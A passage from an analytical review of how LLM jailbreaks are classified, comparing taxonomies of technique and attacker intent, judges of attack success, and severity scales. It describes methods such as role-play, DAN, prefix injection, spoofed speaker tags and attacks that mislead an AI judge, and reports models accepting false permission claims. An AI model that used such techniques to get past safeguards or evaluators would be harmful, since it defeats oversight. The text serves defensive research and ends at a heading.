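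Bisconti and colleagues found that, within several model families, the smaller models refused poems more often than the larger ones, which counts against the surface explanation. They suggest that a small model may be unable to interpret a metaphor and so never recovers the harmful request. If so, the attack depends on the model interpreting figurative language, not just on surface form. The study compared poems with plain prose. Testing metaphorical prose and literal verse as well would help to separate the effect of metaphor from that of verse form.

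Other papers also differ on which level verse belongs to. *Guarding the Guardrails* gives a line addressed to a muse as an example of semantic rewriting. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) links the effect of verse to safeguards that fail to recognise harmful intent outside "instructional prose". That explanation concerns genre, which suggests that verse belongs at the pragmatic level.

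The same disagreement extends to tone. *Say It Differently* (2025) rewrote harmful requests to sound polite, fearful or curious. It describes these tones as surface features that leave the meaning unchanged, and contrasts them with role-plays, which it considers deeper and semantic. Rao and colleagues would call both pragmatic, since pleading is one of their examples. Linguists would probably agree with them about politeness, a standard topic in pragmatics.

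The level assigned to an attack can affect how a developer responds. The obvious defence against an orthographic attack is to decode the text before a filter checks it. That works for Base64, but no program can simply decode a metaphor, so a developer who files verse under orthography may choose the wrong defence. Damianakis and Psounis have a similar problem, because they put verse in their obfuscation class and recommend defending against the whole class with decoding and with filters that detect improbable text.

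### Are the five levels exhaustive?

Rao and colleagues believe that their five levels cover every possible technique for attackers without access to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because they derived the levels from first principles. They do not claim the same for the sub-types, which they drew from attacks they had seen.

They do not spell out the derivation, but one can be reconstructed. An attacker without access to the parameters can reach the model only through text. Every text has a written form, words, a structure, a literal meaning and a use in context. If one text succeeds where another fails, the two must differ in at least one of these respects, so every attack belongs to at least one level. Some poems belong to two levels, but categories can overlap and still cover every attack.

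This argument holds for attacks that consist of a single text, but it would hold equally well for any other text. It shows that every such attack will get a label, but not that the label identifies what made the attack work. The argument is weaker still because the terms are used by analogy. Linguistics might support the claim that its own levels cover all of language, but that support doesn't extend to a lexical level whose main example contains no meaningful words. Many linguists also draw the levels differently, separating morphology from syntax and adding levels for sound and for discourse (the organisation of whole texts and conversations).

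Attacks that imitate the format of a conversation are hard to classify by linguistic level because there is no discourse level. Damianakis and Psounis call these attacks structural spoofing. The attacker copies the tags that mark who is speaking, or invents an earlier reply by the assistant, so that the text seems to come from a more trusted source. A copied tag could be orthographic because it uses special characters, lexical because it must match an exact string, morpho-syntactic because it changes the structure of the input, or pragmatic because it changes who seems to be speaking. Damianakis and Psounis found invented exchanges of this kind among Rao and colleagues' example attacks, but no category that names them.

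Some attacks do not depend on the wording. A user can send the same plain request until the model happens to comply, which worked well in Chouldechova and colleagues' tests of Llama 2. The scheme would call the request a direct instruction and therefore semantic, although it succeeded by chance. Some services also let users change how randomly the model chooses its words. That requires no access to the parameters and no change to the text, so it falls outside all five levels. Rao and colleagues could reply that they define a jailbreak as malicious text and classify only how the attacker builds it. Their appendix does assume that users can act on the system only through text, which also rules out attacks hidden in images or sound. That assumption makes the claim easier to defend, but the claim then covers fewer attackers than the main text suggests.

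The condition about parameters seems to exclude the only example of a lexical attack, because the program that produced it needed a model's parameters to choose its swaps. An attacker can get around the condition by finding a string on an open model and sending it to a closed one. The condition would be clearer if it concerned what the attacker does to the target model. It would then exclude attackers who retrain the model or alter its internal activity, and include anyone who sends it text, however they found that text.

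Later schemes come with weaker claims of completeness. *AI Security Leaderboard* describes its list as a representative working set, not an exhaustive one. Damianakis and Psounis call their six classes a heuristic and would add a seventh if attackers found a way to influence the model through some other part of the text. Rao and colleagues do not say what would make them add a sixth level, and their pragmatic level is broad enough to cover almost any new trick. That makes their claim hard to refute but less useful to a tester, who could try one attack at every level and still leave out 39 of the 40 persuasion techniques.

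## Classifying attacks by what the attacker wants

Linguistic levels describe how an attacker writes a text but not why. A user who sends the translation assistant a command in leetspeak may want its developer instructions, a forbidden recipe or amusement. Rao and colleagues therefore give each attack a second label for its intent.

### Three intents

They distinguish three broad intents:

- In information leakage, the attacker wants something that users should not have access to. The best-known sub-type is prompt leaking, and the others are revealing private information and displaying copyrighted material. Gandalf, an online game from the company Lakera, is built on this intent: players try to make a model reveal a password.
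- In misaligned content generation, the attacker wants content that conflicts with the system's ethical principles or goals. The sub-types include fake, hateful and abusive content, and content that helps someone cause harm, such as instructions for making a bomb.
- In performance degradation, the attacker only wants the system to do worse at a task it can do. The sub-types are denial of service, where the model outputs little or nothing, and goal hijacking, where it prints a phrase that the attacker chose.

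The categories overlap. Rao and colleagues point out that leakage and misaligned content also degrade performance, because an assistant that is printing its instructions is not translating. They reserve the performance degradation label for attackers with no other aim, but break this rule in one of their examples, a role-play in which the model speaks as a murderer. They label it as both misaligned content and performance degradation, because the model will no longer do its original task. The second label describes an effect that the attacker may not care about. An attack can also leak information without degrading performance, if the assistant translates a sentence correctly and then adds its developer instructions.

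Lists of harms can have a similar overlap. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) sorts requests using a list of 17 harms, including "Illegal Activities". Many of the other harms are also illegal, so a more specific category takes priority whenever one fits. In Rao and colleagues' scheme, an attack likewise counts as performance degradation when neither of the other two intents fits. The user who wants "Hello" in Hindi is seeking neither secrets nor harmful content, so the request falls into this category, although the user probably does not care how well the assistant translates into Spanish.

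Some of Rao and colleagues' test attacks fit two categories of intent. In their list for a code-writing application, they label a request for code to hotwire a car "goal hijack", which counts as performance degradation. But they also give hotwiring a car as an example of misaligned content. In their list for translation, an order to swear at the user has the same label, although abusive content is a sub-type of misaligned content. Either category is defensible, because each attack replaces the application's task and also asks for bad content. The totals for each intent therefore depend on which category the person counting chooses.

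### Aims and outcomes

Attackers do not always get what they want. Rao and colleagues use the same categories for the attacker's aim and for what the model actually did, and they distinguish three outcomes. Suppose a user tries to get the translation assistant's developer instructions:

1. The assistant prints them. The attack has succeeded and achieved its aim.
2. The assistant stops answering. Rao and colleagues count this attack as successful, because the assistant no longer does its task, but the user has learned nothing. The intent was information leakage and the outcome was performance degradation.
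3. The assistant translates the user's order into Spanish. The attack has failed.

A developer needs to know about both the silent assistant and the leak, since both are faults, but an estimate of what attackers gain should include only the leak.

The two counts can rank models in opposite orders. Rao and colleagues had human annotators examine a sample of 800 attacks on four models. OPT, an open model from Meta, departed at least partly from its task in 58% of cases, the highest rate of the four, but gave the attacker what they wanted in only 11%, the lowest. The figures for FLAN-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, were 34% and 20%. Both models sometimes summarised articles that did not exist, which no attacker had requested. A weak model may make such mistakes on ordinary inputs too, so the count of departures probably includes some that had little to do with the attacks.

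### Other ways to sort goals

Misaligned content is by far the broadest of the three intents. Rao and colleagues include in it most of the forbidden areas that Shen and colleagues studied, such as hate speech, fraud, malware and pornography. Other researchers divide attackers' goals differently because they use the labels for other purposes.

For NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that also covers tampering with training data. They distinguish four objectives for attacks on generative models:

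- Availability breakdown means disrupting other people's or programs' access to the system.
- Integrity violation means making the system fail at its intended task and produce output that serves the attacker.
- Privacy compromise means obtaining restricted information, such as training data or documents that the model can read.
- Misuse enablement means getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

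The taxonomy is meant to give the writers of standards and security guides a common vocabulary. It groups bomb-making and hate speech together as misuse. Vassilev and colleagues justify this by noting that the techniques for getting around restrictions are often the same for different kinds of misuse.

Their definition of availability also separates two cases that Rao and colleagues would both call denial of service. A user who orders the translation assistant to say nothing denies service only to themselves, but someone who hides the same order in a web page denies it to everyone who asks for a translation of that page.

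Benchmarks use lists of harmful content categories. Maple and colleagues have eleven: three broad kinds of crime (violent, non-violent and sex-related), child sexual exploitation, sexual content, hate, defamation, violations of privacy or of intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm. These categories let them compare how models handle each harm and how much a jailbreak changes the result. They judge the model's response regardless of what the user intended. They also argue that a benchmark for buyers or regulators should state which harms it leaves out and why. Several other benchmarks have their own lists, so results for a particular harm on one benchmark do not apply to another.

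The kind of harm also affects what counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues note that help with a harmful activity may have to be correct and usable to cause harm, whereas harassing text may be harmful in itself.

Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of the Jailbreak*, sort requests into 13 types of cyber-attack, such as phishing, keylogging and password cracking, and a fourteenth class for everything else. They link the classes to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real intruders use, so that security teams can decide which attacks to defend against first. They recommend prioritizing malware, social engineering and phishing.

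The evidence for that ranking is thin. Hossain and colleagues combined 125 plain requests with 912 sets of tactics for disguising them, which gave 114,000 attacks. Most of the models that labelled the requests put about 912 attacks in each of the backdoor and password-cracking classes, which suggests that each class contained a single plain request. Success rates were between 97% and 100% in every class, so the ranking depends instead on a score for the wording of each attack and on the number of attacks in each class. Malware made up 302 of the 500 attacks in this comparison, but that number reflects the source datasets and is weak evidence of what criminals request.

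The labels are also uncertain. Six language models voted on the class of each plain request, and two human experts checked a sample of 300 prompts. The experts agreed with each other on 73% of the sample but on only 30% of the social engineering prompts. On prompts about attacks through USB devices, they agreed with each other 97% of the time but never with the models. Some example requests are defensive, such as one for a summary of the risks of untrusted USB devices and ways to control them. The class of such a request describes its topic, but the person asking may well want to prevent an attack.

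The table applies the wording of each scheme to six goals, most of which the papers do not discuss.

| Attacker's goal | Rao and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | Maple and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the developer instructions | Information leakage | Privacy compromise | Not tested | No specific class |
| Print a silly phrase instead of a translation | Performance degradation | Integrity violation | Not a listed harm | No specific class |
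| Silence the assistant with text hidden in a web page | Performance degradation | Availability breakdown | Not tested | No specific class |
| Get the text of a copyrighted book | Information leakage | Privacy compromise or misuse enablement | Intellectual property | No specific class |
| Get an email that tricks people into revealing passwords | Misaligned content | Misuse enablement | Non-violent crimes | Phishing |
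| Get a program that floods a website with traffic | Misaligned content | Misuse enablement | Non-violent crimes | Denial of service |

The same name can stand for different goals. Rao and colleagues use "denial of service" for attacks that stop the model from responding, while Hossain and colleagues use it for attacks that get the model to help disable someone else's computers. Merging two datasets by label name would mix up these goals.

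### Are technique and intent independent?

Rao and colleagues call technique and intent "orthogonal" because attackers can combine them freely. Their test attacks on the code-writing application support this, covering 17 of the 18 possible pairs of six techniques and three aims (goal hijacking, prompt leaking and denial of service). The missing pair is an unfinished sentence meant to stop the model from responding, but their attacks on a text classifier include one.

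But techniques and intents that combine freely may still not be statistically independent. Independence would mean that knowing an attack's technique gives no information about its intent. In symbols, independence requires this for every pair:

P(technique and intent) = P(technique) × P(intent)

As an invented example, suppose a company records 100 attacks on its translation assistant:

| | Wants forbidden content | Wants developer instructions |
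|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 45 | 5 |
| Encoding | 5 | 45 |

Technique and intent are orthogonal in Rao and colleagues' sense because all four combinations occur, but they are not statistically independent. Half the attacks are role-plays and half seek forbidden content, so independence would put 25 attacks in each combination. Instead, knowing that an attack is a role-play lets you guess its intent correctly 90% of the time.

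A tester who wants to try every technique with every intent only needs the two to combine freely. Someone comparing the success rates of techniques in real attacks also has to check whether attackers' choice of technique depends on their intent, because a technique that people mostly use for easy goals will look more effective than it is.

An attacker's choice of technique probably depends partly on the goal. Claiming to be a security tester might explain a request about breaking into a server, but not a request for a racist joke. *Guarding the Guardrails* reports on a challenge in which people attacked models across nine tasks. Placing the request in a harmless-looking context was the most common technique on its own, with 51 uses, and the only one that succeeded at least once on every task. Participants tried DAN on only some of the tasks. One task, which involved an arbitrary restriction,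 had a 48% success rate, high enough to distort the comparison between techniques. Excluding that task, DAN was the most effective composite attack, with a 31.8% success rate.

Prefix injection succeeded 19 times, a rate of 31.1%, so people used it about 61 times, or roughly seven times per task if they spread it evenly. With so few attempts, a technique could easily fail on one task by chance.

Hossain and colleagues applied all 912 sets of tactics to every request, so technique and class are independent by design. Their dataset can therefore show how a disguise scores on different classes of request, but not which disguises criminals choose for which purpose. They report that role-play and invented contexts dominate the effective attacks in every class, while tactics such as moral justification are concentrated in some classes. Role-play and invented contexts may dominate only because they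 are common among the 912 sets.

A technique could also be equally common for every intent but work better for some than for others. Maple and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of disguising a request depends on the harm. When requests were disguised, the share of unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to about 16.7% for violent crimes but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. These figures combine all the techniques, so they do not show which technique works best for which harm. They also come from only 24 requests per harm, each given to eight models, so the 1.56% represents three unsafe responses out of 192.

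### The same words from different people

The main difficulty with classifying attacks by intent is that the text does not reveal it. A competitor who wants to copy the translation assistant, a tester hired by its developer, and a curious student might all ask for its developer instructions in the same words. Rao and colleagues knew the aim of each attack in their experiments because they had prepared the attacks themselves. Their automated intent test could not tell these three people apart because it uses only the output.

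Users can give a reason for asking, but it may be false. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, published a study of chat logs and files from people who had used AI models for hacking, fraud and security research. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that the hackers had exposed the material online by mistake. The material included logs from coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex.

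Talos found that people usually claimed they were allowed to do what they were asking about, and the model complied, often without requesting proof. Some claimed to own the computers involved. Others said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays people to report flaws in its systems. Talos found no sophisticated encodings or elaborate tricks.

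Models sometimes resisted. Several asked for written permission or a link to the bounty programme before they would continue. In one case, a user gave up on a model that kept objecting and switched to one without safety restrictions. Models were also sometimes inconsistent with the same user, refusing one request because the user had no written authorization but accepting others after the user briefly claimed ownership.

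A claim of permission is hard to classify because its category depends on whether it is true. A false claim is a technique that belongs with other kinds of persuasion at Rao and colleagues' pragmatic level, while a true one is an honest explanation and the best evidence of intent that the model has. Detail does not prove that a claim is true. Talos found one set of instructions that listed permitted targets, forbidden targets and the payment for each kind of flaw, and concluded that its owner appeared to be a legitimate researcher, but a criminal could write a similar document.

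Even the investigators, who had whole conversations and the users' files, could not always tell what a user intended. One Brazilian operator had a report attributed to a security company, which suggested legitimate work, but had also tried to guess passwords on a server after acknowledging that it did not belong to the target. In another case, someone who wanted to send bulk email said that the addresses came from former users of their website, and the model dropped its objections. Talos doubted the claim because old forum posts and blogs described the site as harvesting people's contacts without consent. The model could not have learned this from the conversation alone.

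Talos does not report how often false claims work, and it could only study people who had left their logs exposed. The logs also cannot show how often models turn away honest testers. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the models were "in a tough spot", because they also have to help people who look for security flaws for a living.

### Labelling the request instead

One way to avoid the problem is to classify what the user asks for and ignore the motive. Maple and colleagues do this when they sort requests by harm, and Hossain and colleagues do it when they label the plain request before disguising it. The competitor, the tester and the student would then all get the label "information leakage". Annotators can agree on that label without knowing anything about who wrote the text.

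The attacker's motive matters little in a benchmark, because its designers choose the requests and no real attacker is involved. It also matters little when the model should refuse everyone, as with requests for instructions to make a biological weapon.

Motive matters much more when a request is acceptable from some people and not from others. Searching a server for flaws is routine work for its owner but may be a crime for a stranger. A model that ignores motive has to help both or refuse both. It can ask for proof of permission, as some models in the Talos logs did, but that helps only if the model or its operator can check the proof.

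Labels on single requests also miss aims that span many requests. Talos describes a toolkit that divided break-ins among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the whole objective. Its operators described the tasks in neutral words, so someone labelling each request separately might see only ordinary technical tasks. Glukhov and colleagues' mosaic prompts cause the same problem for filters.

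Incident reports also lose information when they label only the request. If a database contains 1,000 requests for phishing emails, the labels don't distinguish those from criminals from those from companies testing their own staff. The right response depends on the motive, because a company may want to ban a criminal but would not ban its own tester. Vassilev and colleagues recommend monitoring users' activity and acting against those whose intentions appear malicious, and suggest that checking users' identities may make this more effective. An incident report could record the request and the motive separately, and leave the motive blank when it is unknown.

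## Judging whether an attack succeeded and how serious it is

Labels for technique and intent don't record whether an attack worked or how much harm it could do. Rao and colleagues ran into the problem of judging success when they tested their classification on nine models in 2023. Two automated judges checked the same outputs and disagreed about almost four in ten of them.

### An experiment on nine models

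Rao and colleagues set up four applications to translate sentences, summarize news articles, write code, and label sentences as hate speech or not. They wrote 55 attacks by hand, drawing on examples from Twitter, videos and earlier research. They paired each of 37 attacks with 100 ordinary inputs, such as sentences to translate, to make their 3,700 prompts. Six of the models came from OpenAI, ranging from the small text-ada to gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. The others were OPT, FLAN-T5 and BLOOM, a large open multilingual model.

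GPT-4 judged whether each output had kept to the application's task. By this measure, cognitive hacking, which includes role-play, was the most successful technique, followed by orthographic attacks. Performance degradation was the most successful intent on almost every model, which Rao and colleagues expected because it is the easiest to achieve. Attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded less often as the models grew larger, up to text-davinci-002. Success rates rose again for gpt-3.5-turbo and code-davinci-002, which Rao and colleagues attribute to further training on instructions or tasks.

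For about 2,400 of the prompts, they also ran the programs that test whether the attacker got the intended result. The table gives the success rate on four of the models.

| | gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-002 | FLAN-T5 | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technique** | | | | |
| Cognitive hacking | 99.5 | 50.2 | 40.3 | 51.2 |
| Direct instruction | 56.9 | 42.2 | 28.3 | 48.9 |
| Few-shot hacking | 50.2 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 52.7 |
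| Unfinished sentence | 49.9 | 0 | 0 | 47.0 |
| Orthographic | 33.4 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 39.7 |
| Indirect task deflection | 0.5 | 0 | 14.9 | 1.0 |
| **Intent** | | | | |
| Goal hijacking | 60.3 | 46.6 | 14.7 | 3.4 |
| Prompt leaking | 99.8 | 64.8 | 51.7 | 99.6 |
| Denial of service | 9.9 | 0 | 3.5 | 9.5 |

Orthographic attacks rank second by GPT-4's verdicts but fifth out of six on three of these models. The effect of model size also reverses. Goal hijacking succeeded at most 2% of the time on OpenAI's three smallest models, but 47% of the time on text-davinci-002 and 60% on gpt-3.5-turbo. A small model often deviates from its task without doing what the attacker asked, so it looks vulnerable if any deviation counts as success but safe if the attacker's goal must be met.

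The comparison between techniques is based on very few attack texts. The figures for cognitive hacking all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 201, which would be the total if two attacks were run on 100 inputs each and a third was run once. A rate of 50.2% is 101 out of 201, so probably one attack worked on every input and another on none. Two different role-plays could have moved cognitive hacking from first place to last.

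The figures for prompt leaking are probably too high. The program looks for five consecutive words from the developer instructions, but some models kept writing after they answered and made up more examples in the same format. Those examples can repeat the words even when nothing has leaked. Rao and colleagues removed this extra text before running the other tests but left it in for prompt leaking.

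Three graduate students checked 800 of the outputs. Two of them labelled each output independently, and the third settled disagreements. OPT departed from its task in 58% of cases and gave the attacker what they wanted in 11%, which is fewer than one in five of its departures. That share was about three in five for FLAN-T5, and about half for both gpt-3.5-turbo (34% and 18%) and code-davinci-002 (27% and 13%).

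Even these human figures are uncertain. In the paper's main results, the rate of satisfied attackers averages about 16% across the four models. In an appendix table comparing the programs with the annotators on 800 outputs, the annotators counted 401 satisfied attackers, or 50%. Rao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Two judges that disagree

Besides asking GPT-4, Rao and colleagues ran their property tests, the programs that check for signs of the original task. The two judges gave these verdicts on 33,705 outputs:

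| | GPT-4: attack failed | GPT-4: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Program: attack failed** | 6,167 | 9,520 |
| **Program: attack succeeded** | 3,582 | 14,436 |

They agreed on 20,603 outputs, or 61%. That sounds better than it is, because two judges who often say "succeeded" will often agree by chance. The program counted 53% of the attacks as successes and GPT-4 counted 71%. If their verdicts had been unrelated, they would still have agreed about 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

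κ = (0.611 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) ≈ 0.20

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The human annotators had a kappa of 0.6 with each other.

The appendix's breakdown of verdicts by task helps explain the gap. Hate speech accounts for 4,445 of the 9,520 cases that only GPT-4 judged successful. The program for that task checked only that the output contained a valid label. If an attacker got the application to call a hateful sentence harmless, that was still a valid label, so the program did not count the attack as a success. It classified none of the 1,109 FLAN-T5 outputs as successful attacks, while GPT-4 classified 695 as successful.

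Summaries account for about seven in ten of the opposite cases, where only the program classified the attack as successful. For this task, the program checked whether the output was shorter than the input, so a long-winded summary could count as a successful attack. A single success rate for all four tasks therefore averages results from programs with quite different faults.

### When the attack fools the judge

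GPT-4 also made mistakes as a judge. In many cases it confused the attack with the developer's instructions and treated the attack as the original task. Suppose a user orders the translation assistant to print a silly phrase, and GPT-4 treats printing the phrase as the assistant's task. It will then wrongly report that the attack failed if the assistant prints the phrase, and that it succeeded if the assistant correctly translates the order into Spanish.

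Rao and colleagues also found that some attacks, especially cognitive hacking, worked on GPT-4 while it was judging them. A reliable way of detecting attacks must itself resist attack, a general problem they call the evaluation paradox. A more capable judge can interpret more of the text it assesses, including any instructions in it.

The property test is a simple program that cannot follow instructions, but attackers can still get past it. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, an attacker orders a code-writing application to say nothing, and it returns a program that prints the word "nothing". The property test passes this output because it is valid code, but GPT-4 can detect that the application has abandoned its task. An order to print a set phrase may mislead GPT-4, but the property test can catch the result because the phrase is not code. Using both judges and having a person review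 their disagreements would catch more errors than using either alone, but in this experiment that person would have had to read about 13,000 outputs.

The paradox is less severe than its name suggests. A judge does not need to read the attack if it receives the plain request and the response, as Xu and colleagues' definition requires. The response may still repeat parts of the attack, but this gives the attacker less influence over the judge than the full attack would. A judge in an experiment can also take much longer to decide than a filter in a live product, so the proofs about fast filters do not rule out a good judge.

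### Correcting for a judge's errors

If people have checked a sample of a judge's verdicts, researchers can use the error rates to correct the rest. Rao and colleagues tried this with GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4 counts *p* attacks as successes and *q* as failures. Their corrected number of successes is:

*p*′ = *p* × TPR + *q* × FNR

TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of real successes that GPT-4 detects, and FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share that it misses. This formula is wrong because it should multiply *p* by precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct, to get the number of correct positive verdicts. Precision and TPR can be very different when successes are rare.

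As an invented example, take 1,000 outputs with 100 real successes, and a judge that is wrong 10% of the time about successes and failures alike:

| | Judge: succeeded | Judge: failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real successes** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Real failures** | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| **Total** | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Rao and colleagues' formula gives 180 × 0.9 + 820 × 0.1 = 244, which is further from the true figure of 100 than the uncorrected count of 180. If the formula instead uses precision (90/180) and the share of negative verdicts that are wrong (10/820), it gives 90 + 10 = 100.

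Precision depends on how common successes are, so a value measured for one technique may not suit another. It is safer to correct the count with the judge's error rates on real successes and real failures, which are more likely to carry over. If the judge flags 180 of 1,000 attempts, and it flags 90% of real successes and 10% of real failures, one subtracts 10% of the total from the count and divides by the difference between the two rates, which gives (180 − 100) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 100 estimated successes.

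Rao and colleagues' formula moves the count of successful attacks towards half the total whenever GPT-4 detects more than half of the real successes. With a true-positive rate of 0.9, for example, it would turn zero positive verdicts in 1,000 into 100 successes. Rao and colleagues report that instruction repetition became much more successful after the correction, and they attribute this to differences between human and automatic judgments. But the formula would have raised the figure anyway if GPT-4 had counted fewer than half of the instruction repetition attacks as successes.

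### From yes or no to degrees

The annotators could label an output "partially misaligned", for instance when a model translated part of a sentence before obeying the attacker. They disagreed about these cases because some annotators were more lenient than others. Later researchers tried to define partial success more precisely.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven well-known jailbreak studies and found that they measured success differently. One checked for stock phrases of refusal, another asked a model whether the response answered the question, and a third scored violations of OpenAI's usage policy from 1 to 5. An evasive response without any stock refusal phrases would count as a successful attack under the first test but not the second.

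StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt at a finer measure. It scores a response on whether the model refused and on how specific and convincing the answer is. But a convincing answer can be wrong. Huang and colleagues also argue that the irrelevant material in many jailbroken responses, such as the story around a role-play, distorts the scores.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, replace the score with five grades. If a cake recipe were forbidden, the grades would work like this:

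| Response to a request for the recipe | Grade | Refusal-phrase test | JailMeter's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apology and a refusal | Rejective | Failed | Failed |
| A history of bakeries | Irrelevant | Succeeded | Failed |
| "Mix the ingredients, then bake them" | Unhelpful | Succeeded | Failed |
| A full recipe with salt in place of sugar | Incorrect | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| A full recipe that works | Successful | Succeeded | Succeeded |

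The FJAR method first has a model prepare a reference for each request, consisting of keywords and a list of what a complete answer would contain. The judge, GPT-5-mini, then checks in order whether the attacked model refused, whether the response is on topic, whether it is detailed enough, and whether it is correct. The grade depends on which check the response fails first.

Liu and colleagues tried five attack methods on four models with 200 harmful requests, and had five graduate students judge the responses by majority vote. Averaged over all 20 combinations of attack and model, the judges' success rates were:

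| Judge | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Graduate students | 11% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 70% |
| GPT-4, scoring harmfulness | 39% |
| StrongREJECT | 21% |
| FJAR without the reference | 19% |
| FJAR | 10% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2% |

The choice of judge can also move an attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom. CodeChameleon is an attack that hides a request in code and encryption. On Vicuna, the refusal-phrase test gave it a 94% success rate, the highest of the five attacks, while the students gave it 2%, the lowest. Vicuna is a small model and apparently could not decode the request, so it neither refused nor answered.

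The grades help explain such failures. Most of the unsuccessful responses were unhelpful, and Liu and colleagues think elaborate disguises distract a model from the request. Another attack, ReNeLLM, sometimes changed the request while rewording it, for example from stealing sensitive information to ordinary theft. A yes-or-no judge that looks only for harmful content counts the answer as a success, although the attacker learned nothing about the original request.

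FJAR's agreement with the students is less certain than the averages suggest, because the averages compare success rates instead of individual verdicts. A judge that missed ten successes and counted ten failures as successes would match the students' rate exactly. The grade "incorrect" also depends on a reference written by GPT-3.5-turbo, and a mistake in that reference could make a wrong answer look right.

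Huang and colleagues did check JailMeter's individual verdicts. They wrote 60 malicious questions, applied 11 jailbreak methods to each, and sent the resulting 660 attacks to GPT-4o mini. They discarded responses with stock refusal phrases, since almost any judge gets those right, and labelled 330 of the others by hand. JailMeter's verdicts matched 321 of the 330 labels (97.27%).

JailMeter divides a response into small pieces and extracts those that bear on the original question. Two models score the extract for relevance, *s_rel*, and conciseness, *s_con*, each between 0 and 1. The method combines the scores as *s_rel* − *β*(1 − *s_con*), where *β* sets the penalty for leftover padding, and repeats the extraction until the combined score stops improving. With *β* = 0.5, an extract that scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.4 for conciseness has a combined score of 0.6. If trimming raises conciseness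 to 0.8 without reducing relevance, the combined score rises to 0.8. A final model receives only the extract and the question, which makes it harder for an attack to mislead that model.

Huang and colleagues still classify each response as a success or a failure, and a successful response need not be correct. It counts as a success if the model understood the question and gave a complete, clear and relevant answer. This suits their purpose of finding out whether the attack defeated the safety training, because a model that tries to help but gets the chemistry wrong has failed to refuse. Estimating what criminals can gain also requires Liu and colleagues' last distinction.

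When an attack spans several messages, JailMeter judges only the model's final response. An attacker who collects a little from each reply could have everything they need before the last one.

### Severity

A fully successful attack can still be harmless. The attacker may have obtained information that any search engine would have found, or discovered a technique that worked only once. In 2026, companies and policy researchers began to propose scales for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

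Anthropic published a draft in June 2026 for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It wrote the draft with partner companies, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in software. Testers score a jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts.
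- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill in using language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A published one gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher keeps secret gets none.

Testers add the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, they stop and assign level 0. Otherwise they may not lower the level, but they may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak exposes one very dangerous flaw in widely used software, or if nobody can fix it soon.

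Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by about the same amount, just as adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers. Nobody has shown that this is true of these scores. If all four scores ran from 0 to 4, a jailbreak that added little capability, scoring 1 for that and 4 on everything else, would total 13. A secret jailbreak that let experts do something entirely new, but was narrow and hard to use, might total only 5. The rule about raising the level exists partly for such cases, but it replaces the arithmetic with somebody's judgment.

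*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a similar set of criteria: universality, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how widely the jailbreak has spread, and depth. Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one reply from one that keeps working through a conversation or a long task in which the model acts on its own. This could matter a great deal for hacking, because a break-in usually takes many steps.

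In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, proposed a rating system in the style of the software scores. It grades jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). All three schemes therefore rate what the attacker gains separately from how widely the technique works.

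### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets forbidden answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. The early DAN role-play was universal, since users could attach it to almost any question. A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few requests.

The distinction applies to a transformation, not a single attacking text. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, one applies the same *τ* to many harmful requests and measures how often the judge accepts the response. That rate depends on which requests are on the list. Suppose a role-play gets a model to help with all 50 hacking tasks on a list but with nothing in biology or chemistry. Anthropic's scale covers only hacking, so the role-play would score high for breadth. On the CNAS scale it would fall in the middle, below jailbreaks that work in several fields.

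Universal jailbreaks are harder to find than narrow ones. CNAS reports that in January 2026, testers found no universal jailbreak for one of Anthropic's defences in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they did find narrow ones. In April, with better attack methods, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

The hours of work a jailbreak takes are a useful measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a ranking by the research group FAR.AI that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A developer can raise that amount even if it never eliminates jailbreaks.

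### The dispute of June 2026

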